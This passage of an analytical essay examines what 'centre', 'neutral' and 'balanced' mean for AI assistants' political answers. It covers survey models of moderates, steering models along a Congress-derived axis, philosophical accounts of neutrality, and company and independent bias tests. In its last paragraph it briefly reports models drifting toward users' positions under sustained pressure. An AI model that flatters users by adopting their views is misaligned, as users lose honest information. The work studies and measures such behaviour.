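In one of Broockman's hypothetical cases, a legislator represents five voters and must vote on five issues. Each voter takes the liberal side on three issues and the conservative side on two, and on each issue, three of the five voters are liberal. A legislator who follows the majority each time casts five liberal votes and looks more left-wing than every constituent. Similarly, an assistant whose centre lens gave the most popular answer to each question could match public opinion on every issue and still look extreme on an overall scale.

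Fowler and colleagues reach a more favourable view of the middle. They used survey answers from 285,485 Americans to sort people into three types, each with its own formula for how likely someone is to say yes to a question:

- **Downsians**, whose name comes from Downs, fit a single left-right line. For person *i* and question *j*, the chance of a yes is Λ(βⱼ(xᵢ − αⱼ)). Here xᵢ is the person's position, αⱼ is the point on the line where opinion on the question divides, and βⱼ is how sharply it divides. The function Λ turns the result into a probability.
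- **Conversians**, whose name comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, have real opinions that don't follow the line. Each of them has the same chance, λⱼ, of saying yes to question *j*.
- **Inattentive** people have a one-in-two chance of saying yes to anything.

The model classified 72.8% of people as Downsian, 20.7% as Conversian and 6.5% as inattentive. Fowler and colleagues then defined moderates as the middle third of the Downsians. In a 2010 survey, these moderates were the most likely to oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15, as one would expect of people with middling views. They were also less likely than liberals or conservatives to hold unpopular positions (defined as those with less than 35% support).

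Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, argue that the method finds too many people who fit the line. Under the method, Downsians can be anywhere along the line, but Conversians must all share one pattern of views, so most people with some other mixture end up closer to the line than to that pattern. They showed this with 2,500 simulated voters who answered 100 questions on two related topics. The model correctly classified voters who were liberal on the first topic and conservative on the second as Conversians, but it classified many of those with the opposite combination as Downsian moderates. It could therefore identify Ana correctly but mistake Ben for Carla, or the other way round. In the real surveys, the Conversian group also leaned in different directions in different years, which suggests that it isn't a stable type of voter.

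The objection weakens the 72.8% figure but doesn't establish the true number. Even if the original estimates are right, a designer of a centre lens should be cautious, because people who scored close to the average had just under a one-half chance of being Conversian. A lens with middling answers on every issue would then suit only a little over half of the people a quiz would direct to it.

### Centre ratings in the news

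The *Los Angeles Times* began attaching political ratings to opinion pieces in March 2025. TheWrap's *LA Times Embraces AI to Give ‘Political Rating’ Bias Meter* lists the five options as Left, Center Left, Center, Center Right and Right. An AI system made with Particle.news assigns the rating, and no journalist reviews it before publication. The newspaper's *L.A. Times Insights* page describes the ratings as showing where an article's views "may fall on the political spectrum". The page doesn't define "Center" or specify whose spectrum this is.

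The feature also summarises each article and offers different views on its topic. Almost at once, the AI added a note that seemed to play down the Ku Klux Klan's racism to a column about the Klan's history in Anaheim, California. The paper removed it. According to AllSides, a company that rates the political bias of news outlets, many critics thought a human editor would have caught the problem. The design was also partly to blame, because a feature that looks for different views on every column treats each one as one side of a legitimate dispute. Deciding whether a view belongs on the map at all is as much a political judgement as deciding where to put it.

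AllSides also checked 33 of the *Los Angeles Times*'s ratings and placed over a third of the articles further left than the paper's AI had. Its chief executive, John Gable, argues that the ratings make the paper look more balanced than it is. AllSides has a stake in this because it sells bias audits to news organisations and worked with the paper from November 2024 to February 2025, but the paper launched a feature that didn't use AllSides' technology. Gable discloses the earlier work and recommends AllSides' tools in the same article.

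The two sets of ratings differ, but without a shared definition of the centre, we can't tell which is correct. AllSides aims to reflect "the average judgment of all Americans", using panels of reviewers from across the political spectrum and surveys in which people rate articles without knowing the source. Los Angeles votes more Democratic than the country as a whole, so a column could be centrist for the city's voters and left-leaning for the nation's. However, there is no evidence that the paper's AI was meant to reflect local opinion, and Gable's explanation that AI systems themselves lean left may well be right. AllSides does at least state whose judgment defines its centre, so readers can understand that definition and object to it.

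Research on automatic classifiers also uses AllSides' ratings. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT models several sets of instructions for sorting news articles into Left, Center and Right. One set defined Center as news that takes a neutral stance or balances left and right viewpoints. Another kept a similar definition but added "support for moderate government intervention and balanced budgets" as a sign of Center, and named BBC News as a typical source.

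These instructions combine at least two ideas, how an article treats its subject and which policies it favours. An angry column demanding a balanced budget supports a "Center" policy but is plainly one-sided. A dry, accurate report on a socialist party's conference shows little bias, although every policy in it may be left-wing. The instructions don't specify which idea should take priority when they conflict. (Neutrality and balance also differ, as the next section explains.) To measure the size of a model's errors, the researchers scored Left as 0, Center as 1 and Right as 2. This makes sense if Center means moderate policies, which can lie between left and right, but less sense if it means an absence of bias, because an unbiased report isn't halfway between two biased ones.

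Wang and colleagues give each article the rating that AllSides gives its publisher, and they call this a reference convention, not objective truth. They also had two trained annotators label 60 articles independently. The annotators agreed with each other on 91.7% of the articles. One matched the publisher labels on 90.0% and the other on 81.7%. Both labelled more of the articles Center than were rated Center by publisher, and their disagreements were mostly about how much slant an article needs before it stops being Center, which is again a question of how wide the band is. For 8 of the 60 articles, GPT's label changed when it had to write a detailed explanation instead of a brief one.

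### Steering along a line drawn from Congress

A perspective setting could be a slider from liberal to conservative answers instead of a menu. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) presents a method that could be used to build one. The method bases the direction from liberal to conservative on the votes of American lawmakers.

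Kim and colleagues started with DW-NOMINATE, a method that places members of Congress closer together the more often they vote the same way. They used only its main scale, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Voteview's *About the project* notes that a second dimension has at times captured divisions within the parties over matters such as slavery, currency and civil rights.

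Even among legislators, a score in the middle of this scale doesn't necessarily mean moderate politics. In June 2019 the method rated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a democratic socialist, as a moderate, according to the title of an article listed on Voteview's *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* page. The method uses legislators' votes but not their reasons, and a Democrat who opposes her party's bill because it doesn't go far enough casts the same vote as a Republican who thinks it goes too far.

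The votes do not fix the zero point either. The formula that Fowler and colleagues used for survey answers depends on xᵢ − αⱼ, the gap between a person's position and a question's dividing point. Adding 1 to every position and every dividing point changes none of the gaps, so the predicted answers stay the same. The data therefore can't show where zero should be, and the researcher has to choose. When Fowler and colleagues compared ideology across surveys, they set zero at the average respondent in each one. A blog post, *What does a DW-NOMINATE score of zero mean?* (2018), applies the same reasoning to Congress. It argues that the scores can show that most Republicans are to the right of Democrats, but not that Republicans are far to the right in any absolute sense.

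Kim and colleagues asked three small open models to write a statement as each of 552 politicians, made up of the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president. They recorded the activity of the models' attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. For each head, they looked for a direction that predicted the politicians' scores. The best heads ranked politicians left out of the fitting in nearly the right order, with correlations of about 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The same directions also predicted Ad Fontes Media's ratings of the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. Ad Fontes uses panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst, so it must have some idea of who counts as a centrist before the rating begins.

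To steer a model, the researchers changed each chosen head's activity *x* to *x* + ασθ, where θ is the direction learned from Congress, σ is how much the head's activity normally varies, and α is the slider setting. They tested α from −30 (more liberal) to +30 (more conservative) and found that text became incoherent beyond that range. At +20, a statement about immigration called for a merit-based system and warned against "socialism or globalism". At −20, it described systemic injustice and the struggle for immigrant rights.

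At α = 0 the formula adds nothing, so the slider starts from the model's ordinary behaviour, which its developer determines. Congress determines only the direction in which the slider moves an answer. Without steering, the model's statement on immigration supported a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. A user could easily take the slider's zero for the political centre.

Whether the starting point is near any centre depends on the measure. GPT-4o rated the unsteered statements from all three models as somewhat liberal, and its ratings of a sample closely matched those of a politically mixed group of ten people. Kim and colleagues also had the models write general essays on the same issues and measured the essays' slant using the directions learned from Congress. The averages were slightly on the conservative side of zero, at about 0.05 for two models and 0.14 for the third. The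 results don't directly contradict each other because the writing tasks differed, but a company could choose between them to show that its model leaned left or right.

Tam's attempt to remove partisanship, described in the opening section, had a similar difficulty. Deleting the partisan direction put the model at zero on the partisan line, but its answers were neutral on one prompt, left-leaning on another and right-leaning on a third. It completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain description of his job and "Repealing Obamacare would" with "lead to a public health crisis", while its answer on Medicare for All still sounded conservative.

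An axis from Congress also fits European politicians less well. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) repeated the first part of the experiment with 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The best correlations were between 0.42 and 0.67, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the US Congress. The age of the data wasn't the main cause, because results for American lawmakers from the same years were almost as good as those for recent ones. Nourji suggests that the models may have seen less English text about European politicians, and that the European left-right line may not match the American one. Of the European members, 57.1% scored to the right of zero, so zero was not their median.

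Nourji also found that the models' activity revealed much of an American politician's ideology even when the models were only asked to spell the politician's name backwards. So the line in these models seems to partly reflect what they have learned about particular people and parties. A slider that moves answers towards "conservative" may partly move them towards the Republican Party's reputation around 2019.

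Instead of using a slider, a company could tell the model to answer as a centrist, but the meaning of "centrist" would then depend on the model. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models told to do this gave much the same answers to a political test as they did with no instruction. If that holds for an assistant's ordinary answers, a "centre" lens would produce much the same answers as the default.

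### Whether an arbitrary centre is a problem

An arbitrary convention can still be useful. Sailors benefit from agreeing that zero longitude runs through Greenwich, even though nothing in nature puts it there. Similarly, a stable political scale lets researchers compare news outlets, or lets a company check whether a new model has drifted from the old one. Wang and colleagues defend their labels on these grounds, as simple, transparent and reproducible. The left-right axis also carries some information, since a direction learned from politicians' names could predict the slant of news outlets too.

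This is a good defence of having a scale, but a weaker defence of labelling a button "centre", because many people hear "centre" as praise, whereas nobody thinks Greenwich is more reasonable than other places. (A later section looks at whether a middle option attracts people for this reason.) A scale keeps much of its benefit without a zero point. Moving every position on a line by the same amount doesn't change their order, so "to the left of this assistant's default" stays true wherever zero is. A company could use labels like that without claiming to have found the middle, although it would still have to choose the axis.

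Disclosing the definition removes more of the difficulty. If a company said that "centre" meant "halfway between the typical positions of Democratic and Republican senators in 2026", an outsider could check the claim, which is hard to do with "centre" alone. A socialist or a libertarian could also see why the result was far from their own views. The choice of definition would still be political, and the company would have to update it as the parties moved. Many users will never open the explanation, but journalists and researchers could use it to hold the company to its definition.

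A harder objection to answer is that some positions are central on any reasonable map. Fowler and colleagues report support for police body cameras among 76% of conservatives, 90% of moderates and 93% of liberals. An assistant that endorsed body cameras would be close to the median of each group, so it would not matter how the centre was calculated. The third step of the argument therefore fails for some questions, and "centre" is not always meaningless.

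A perspective setting makes little difference in such cases, however. A liberal lens and a conservative lens could give nearly the same reply on body cameras, although people choose a lens because they expect political answers to differ. Agreement across one country's political map may also not hold in other countries. In the same American surveys, 95% of conservatives and 72% of liberals supported tougher "three strikes" prison sentences for repeat offenders. An assistant that treated this support as the obvious centre might surprise users in countries where such sentences are rare.

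## What "neutral", "balanced" and "objective" claim

A company that doesn't want to defend a particular map of politics can avoid the word "centre" and call its default "neutral", "balanced" or "objective" instead. None of these words needs a midpoint between left and right. However, people use them for at least six different things:

- **Aim:** the developer does not intend to favour either side.
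- **Treatment:** the assistant handles matching requests from opposite sides in the same way.
- **Space:** an answer gives each side the same amount of room.
- **Effect:** an answer moves opinion no further towards one side than towards the other.
- **Approval:** the same share of people on each side approves of the answer.
- **Accuracy:** the answer gives a correct picture of the facts, including how far experts agree.

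Political philosophers have long argued about whether neutrality depends on aim, treatment or effect, usually with governments in mind. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten gives cases where a policy is neutral in one sense but not another. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion official because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, and have no view on whether the religion is true. Their aim is neutral between religions, but they treat the religions unequally. Or suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. It treats softball and cricket players equally, but if hardly anyone in the town plays cricket, only the softball players will have enough people for a game. Patten prefers to define neutrality as equal treatment, because almost every policy helps some ways of life more than others, and a state that had to equalise effects could do very little.

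The invented cases below distinguish all six senses for an AI assistant. The entries for effect and approval are assumptions, because only an experiment could settle them.

| Case | Aim | Treatment | Space | Effect | Approval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether human activity is warming the planet, an assistant gives each side a paragraph, as though scientists were split. Some readers start to doubt the science, and people who accept it object. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
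| An assistant gives each side of the death penalty debate an accurate paragraph. Both sides approve equally, but one paragraph contains a fact that changes many minds. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asked who won the 2020 US presidential election, an assistant answers "Joe Biden". Nobody changes their mind, but some Trump supporters object. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Through a quirk of its training, an assistant jokes about one party's leaders but refuses to joke about the other's. The jokes change no minds, but one side resents them. | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
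| A company that wants a president re-elected makes its assistant refuse all election questions. Both sides are equally annoyed, and the little-known challenger loses votes. | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Any two columns differ in at least one row, so no two of the senses are the same.

The climate answer is an example of false balance. Each sentence in it could be true, since some people do reject the scientific consensus, but giving their view half the answer suggests that it has half the evidence. The same layout doesn't mislead in this way on the death penalty, where much of the disagreement is about what justice requires. A "balanced" setting that always splits its answers in two will therefore suit disputes about values but mislead people about settled facts. Many political questions, including the one about the minimum wage, involve both.

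In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) argues that a shift in users' voting intentions does not prove that a model is biased. The paper describes an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which conversations with several language models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points. Equal effect may seem the most natural goal to people who worry that AI will sway elections. A developer could train a model to have no effect on voting intentions, but this would reward the model for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. Stray instead considers how the change came about, for example whether the model left out important information.

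"Objective" is the hardest of the three words to define. In ordinary use, it suggests that the facts settle the matter. When OpenAI promised in July 2025 that ChatGPT would be objective by default, it explained that the goal was to help users explore several perspectives rather than to offer a single answer. That is closer to giving views equal space than to accuracy. Stray sets "objectivity" aside as too incoherent to be useful.

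### Joseph Raz and degrees of neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Raz defined neutrality strictly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). By his definition, people who can affect the fortunes of two rivals are neutral only if they help or hinder both equally, and do so because the effect is equal. Raz called this "principled neutrality" and used "by-product neutrality" for cases where the equality is accidental.

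Raz held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, because people can help or hinder others by different amounts. A mediator who spends ten hours with one party and nine with the other is not completely neutral, but is much closer to it than one who spends ten hours with one party and one hour with the other. An assistant can likewise fall short of neutrality by a little or a lot.

Such comparisons need a baseline. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) recounts Raz's example of a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, in which Uruguay had no ties with either side. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something that only one of them lacked. If withholding it counts as hindering that country, staying out of the war was not neutral. But most people would say Uruguay broke its neutrality if it began shipments after the fighting started. The same problem arises when an assistant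 refuses to write campaign speeches. Compared with a world without the assistant, the refusal leaves both candidates where they were, but compared with a world in which it helps everybody, the refusal does more harm to the candidate who can't afford a speechwriter.

Raz also separated neutrality from fairness, using a story by the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. The older and stronger child will win whether he stays out of it or helps both equally. He may be neutral, but the younger child has good reason to call him unfair.

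Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and adds an arithmetical argument. If one person wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, supplying 1 unit is equally far from what each wants. If a third person wants 1 unit, no amount is equally far from what all three want. The state could get nearer to equality by supplying 1,000 units, which is almost equally far from what each person wants but useful to none of them. An assistant that refused every political question would be neutral in roughly this way, since it would be about equally unhelpful to everyone who asked one.

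Raz's point about degrees still partly holds despite this argument, because anyone who has chosen a sense of neutrality and a baseline can measure the distance from that baseline. A company could show, for instance, that its new model divides space more equally than its old one. But it couldn't conclude that the new model was more neutral overall, because the same change might have made approval less equal.

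### Eight approximations and their costs

The best-known attempt to apply Raz's idea to AI is *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025). They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no system can fully achieve it, for several reasons. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. A moderate answer is still a political position, and silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can be sure of a developer's intentions or foresee every consequence of an answer. Training data and human raters introduce bias. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so it may be neutral on average yet biased in a particular reply.

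The argument about tolerance is weaker than the others. Patten accepts that neutrality rests on values that are not themselves neutral, but does not see this as a problem. The United States would still be neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway if it stayed out purely to please Sweden. Similarly, an AI company might want an even-handed assistant because it hopes to sell to both parties, and this motive wouldn't make the assistant's answers less even-handed. The argument does rule out the stronger claim that a neutral assistant is entirely outside politics.

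Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for approximations of neutrality. They propose eight and rate each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (users' control over what they can find out).

| Technique | How it works | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Usefulness, user agency |
| Avoidance | It gives related information but not a direct answer | Clarity, user agency |
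| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It responds consistently, whoever asks and whichever side the topic concerns | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer documents the whole system's biases | Safety, fairness |
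| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases compete | Safety, clarity |

The ratings are broad judgements, and the details matter more. Refusal is fair only if the assistant refuses both sides alike. Avoidance can introduce its own slant. For example, an assistant asked how much of a budget should go to schools might state the current share, which some readers would take as an endorsement. Pluralism requires someone to decide which viewpoints are reasonable, and it can make weak claims look as credible as strong ones.

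A perspective setting comes closest to reflective neutrality, except that the user picks the leaning. A liberal and a conservative who each choose their own lens get equal treatment, but neither gets an answer that gives the other side equal space. It is hard to call such an answer neutral, and Fisher and colleagues rate the technique lower on fairness. A clear label on the lens would add output transparency. Gab defends Arya as a Christian and conservative chatbot that counterbalances a liberal market, which is a version of neutrality through diversity. Fisher and colleagues say that this approach works only if users know each system's biases, which they usually don't. They suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a system's leanings by subject, with separate labels for different countries.

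The researchers also sorted several models' answers by technique. They thought a direct answer was best for questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. Someone who regards these rights as beyond dispute would see those answers as false balance. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the right technique for each kind of question subjectively, and any designer of a "balanced" setting would have to make the same kind of choice.

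### Maximum equal approval, step by step

Stray's own proposal is to let people on each side of a dispute decide whether an answer is neutral. The best answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their perspective, provided that the same percentage of each side agrees. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. A company could apply it as follows:

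1. Choose a disputed question and divide people by their own position on it.
2. Write several candidate answers.
3. Ask people on each side whether each answer fairly includes their view, and work out the share who agree.
4. Discard any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other.
5. From the answers that remain, choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides.

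Suppose the question is whether to raise the minimum wage, and a survey gives these invented results:

| Candidate answer | Supporters of a rise who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines to discuss the subject | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| B: gives the best case for each side | 66% | 68% | 2 points |
| C: argues for a rise | 85% | 40% | 45 points |

Answer A, the refusal, has no gap, but step 4 eliminates it because B does better with both sides. C survives that step because no other answer pleases supporters as much. B then wins because its gap is much smaller than C's. Without step 4, A would have won.

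Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, write the rule for two sides as

y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P.

s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' scores for answer y, and P is the Pareto frontier, the set of answers that remain after step 4. The chosen answer, y*, is the one in P with the smallest difference between its scores. If small changes of wording could produce every achievable mix of approval, the frontier would be an unbroken line, and exactly one point on it would have equal scores.

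With only a few candidates, the way the gap is measured can affect which answer wins. Imagine a fourth answer that 80% of supporters and 67% of opponents call fair. Under the rule above, B still wins, because its gap is 2 points and the new answer's is 13. Under a rule based only on approval from the less satisfied side, the new answer would win by 67% to 66%. Choosing B for its more equal approval would mean 14 points less approval among supporters and only one point more among opponents. Stray and colleagues found that the choice of rule made little difference to the winners in their own data.

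They defend the test by arguing that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, an idea they take from research on mediation. They would rather have some widely trusted AI systems than a separate source for each camp, although they accept there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy.

An accurate answer may still lose approval, however, if many people on one side believe something false and mark it down for correcting them. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave testing this to future research. Someone must also decide which groups count as sides. One method Stray and colleagues suggest would guarantee a place to any sufficiently like-minded group above a certain size, however implausible its view. Critics of formal equality might object that treating unequal groups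 alike preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one.

One side may also rate all answers more harshly. If opponents of a higher minimum wage distrusted AI and marked every answer down by 10 points, the two sides' ratings of B would no longer be close to equal, and the test would favour an answer that leaned towards the opponents. A company using this test would need to check for this difference before calling the winner neutral.

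### How 7,434 Americans rated the answers

Stray and colleagues tried the definition on 20 issues that Americans disagree about, including abortion, gun control and deportation. They chose disputes about values rather than facts. For each issue they used 10 questions that ranged from strongly for a policy to strongly against it, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Each question received eight answers. Five were the default replies of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one for the policy, one against it, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

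The 7,434 participants, all from the United States, each gave their own position on four issues and read one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, producing 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). A score of 0.68 is therefore an average level of agreement, not the percentage of people who approved.

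Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Averaged over all 20 issues, people on the conservative side gave 0.74 to answers written from their own perspective, 0.68 to balanced answers and 0.47 to answers from the liberal side. People on the liberal side gave 0.75 to answers from their own perspective, 0.69 to balanced answers and 0.48 to answers from the conservative side. Each side's approval was less than 10% lower for balanced answers than for answers from its own perspective. The balanced answer was the maximum equal approval answer on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer was on more than 15%.

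Some losses were larger than the averages. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. Some written comments fit this explanation. One participant wrote that there was no place for school vouchers and that "there are not two sides of this coin". But equal paragraphs can contain arguments of unequal strength, so weak arguments for one side may explain part of the loss.

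The drop in scores also depends on what people are asked. When they rated the statement "This AI response is fair", balanced answers scored on average no more than 2% lower than one-sided ones. This statement is closer to Stray's original definition, which is based on whether an answer fairly includes a person's view. People apparently like an answer less when it includes their opponents' case, but they hardly think it less fair. A company trying to justify the word "neutral" therefore has more reason to look at fairness than at approval, which would matter more to a company worried about losing customers.

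Among the defaults, GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama all scored higher with the liberal side. GPT had the widest gap, at 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives. Grok was almost level, at 0.61 and 0.60, but it was not the most neutral by the study's definition, because on 95% of the issues some other answer scored higher with one side and at least as high with the other. Grok's average also combined opposite leanings, since it scored higher with liberals on abortion and affirmative action, and higher with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

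The divisions did not all follow the liberal-conservative line. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a large set of answers. The strongest pattern separated liberals from conservatives, but opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it, and many participants held both liberal and conservative positions. A test that sorted people by party would therefore put some of them on the wrong side of a particular dispute. Sorting them by their position on each issue avoids this and removes the need to locate a political centre.

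The study supports balanced answers on disputes about values, at least for American readers who see one short reply. It didn't test settled factual questions, where the same format could mislead people. Participants rarely disliked the balanced answers, but when they did, they complained of false balance more often than when they disliked the default answers.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic turn the words into scores

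AI companies have written their own tests. Stray and colleagues link this to the White House's July 2025 demand for "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, had been reporting on political bias since February of that year.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five framings: liberal and emotionally charged, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative, and conservative and charged. On immigration, the charged liberal question attacks "racist border militarization", while its conservative counterpart complains of an invasion. A language model then grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

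- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering one side more fully when several views are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one
- refusing a political question without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. Stray and colleagues also found that people approved less of answers to charged questions. Both results suggest that a test using only polite, neutral questions would make assistants look better than they are.

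OpenAI's test mainly measures treatment and space. It doesn't measure whether people on either side approve or whether their opinions change, and it has no separate score for accuracy. OpenAI wrote sample answers to illustrate what it means by objectivity and used them to check the grader, so a low score shows that a model meets OpenAI's standard. Even those sample answers did not score zero. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models under test. The test leaves out web search, so it can't detect a slant in the sources an assistant finds.

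OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes replies about nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 were political and a tenth of those were biased, the overall rate would be 0.01%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses the word "even-handedness" and defines it through pairs of requests. One prompt might ask for an essay defending Democratic health policy and the other for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks include arguments, stories and jokes as well as questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the results:

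| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The companies have since released newer models, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking. Anthropic treated the differences among the top four as too small to matter. It ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the others with one, and warns that system prompts can noticeably change a model's score. This difference may partly explain GPT-5's lower result.

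Anthropic's main test of even-handedness measures whether a model treats opposing sides equally, so a model can pass by writing two equally forceful, completely one-sided essays. That is reasonable when users ask for an essay on one side, but a user who sees "even-handed" on a label may expect both sides in every reply. Anthropic measured separately how often models acknowledged opposing views, and the highest scorer, Opus 4.1, did so in 46% of responses.

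The test measures even-handedness, not accuracy or changes in opinion. The grader looks for evidence of similar strength in both answers. When the evidence favours one side, a model that reports it accurately may have to give unequal answers, while a model that invents evidence for the weaker side could look more even-handed.

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and it wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise. Only people on each side can confirm whether it has succeeded, but Anthropic's test used AI graders and checked them against each other. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. High agreement shows that the graders apply the instructions consistently, but they could still miss the same problems.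 Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

Stray and colleagues criticise company tests as proprietary and vague about their methods. This criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun the test. They also object that the tests don't use human judgements of the answers, which is true of both companies' main scores.

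Llama 4 Maverick's results show how much the choice of test can matter. It came last by a wide margin on even-handedness, yet in the approval study its default answers scored 0.70 with liberals and 0.59 with conservatives, a slightly smaller gap than GPT 5.4's. Anthropic gave Llama a system prompt, while Stray and colleagues used minimal prompting. The tasks also differed, and a model that doesn't reliably write partisan essays on request may still answer a political question in a way both sides find tolerable.

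## Whether assistants behave as their labels say

OpenAI and Anthropic grade their assistants with tests they wrote themselves. Journalists, academics and think tanks have run other tests, and these often give conflicting results for the same assistant, mainly because they require different kinds of answers.

### Six chatbots and 30-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind six chatbots, which Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, lists as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya. Researchers had designed the questions to gauge how chatbots respond to hot-button issues, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Post turned personalisation off and limited each answer to 30 words. Its journalists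 then recorded whether the answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today's *ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok* (2026) reports the shares for four of the chatbots:

| Chatbot | Left-leaning only | Both sides | Right-leaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini | 7% | 93% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 30 answers per chatbot, which would make each answer worth about three percentage points. ChatGPT gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Grok gave 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, so a slightly different list of questions could have reversed its lean to the left.

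Arya is the clearest example of an assistant that didn't match its label in this test. Gab markets it as conservative, but The Decoder reports that it leaned left more often than not. ChatGPT's result also fits poorly with OpenAI's promise of an objective default.

The word limit makes "balance" hard to judge, however. This 27-word reply mentions both sides but has no room for figures: "Supporters say a higher minimum wage lifts families out of poverty. Opponents say it destroys jobs, especially for young workers. Studies disagree about how many jobs disappear." A chatbot that usually states a view and then discusses the objections at length might have to drop the objections and look one-sided. Another that usually gives one side three paragraphs and the other a sentence could look balanced, because at this length each side gets only a sentence.

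The coding also records only whether each side is mentioned, not whether it is presented fairly. Gemini's 93% therefore shows that it often mentions both sides, which would be false balance on a settled question of fact.

Longer conversations can reverse the ranking. Vetto published a test in which simulated users with nine combinations of social and economic views put models under sustained rhetorical pressure. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time on a single attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the version in the Post's test, passed 30% and came last. The most common failure was drifting towards the user's position, which a test of single 30-word answers can't detect. Four AI models judged the test, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

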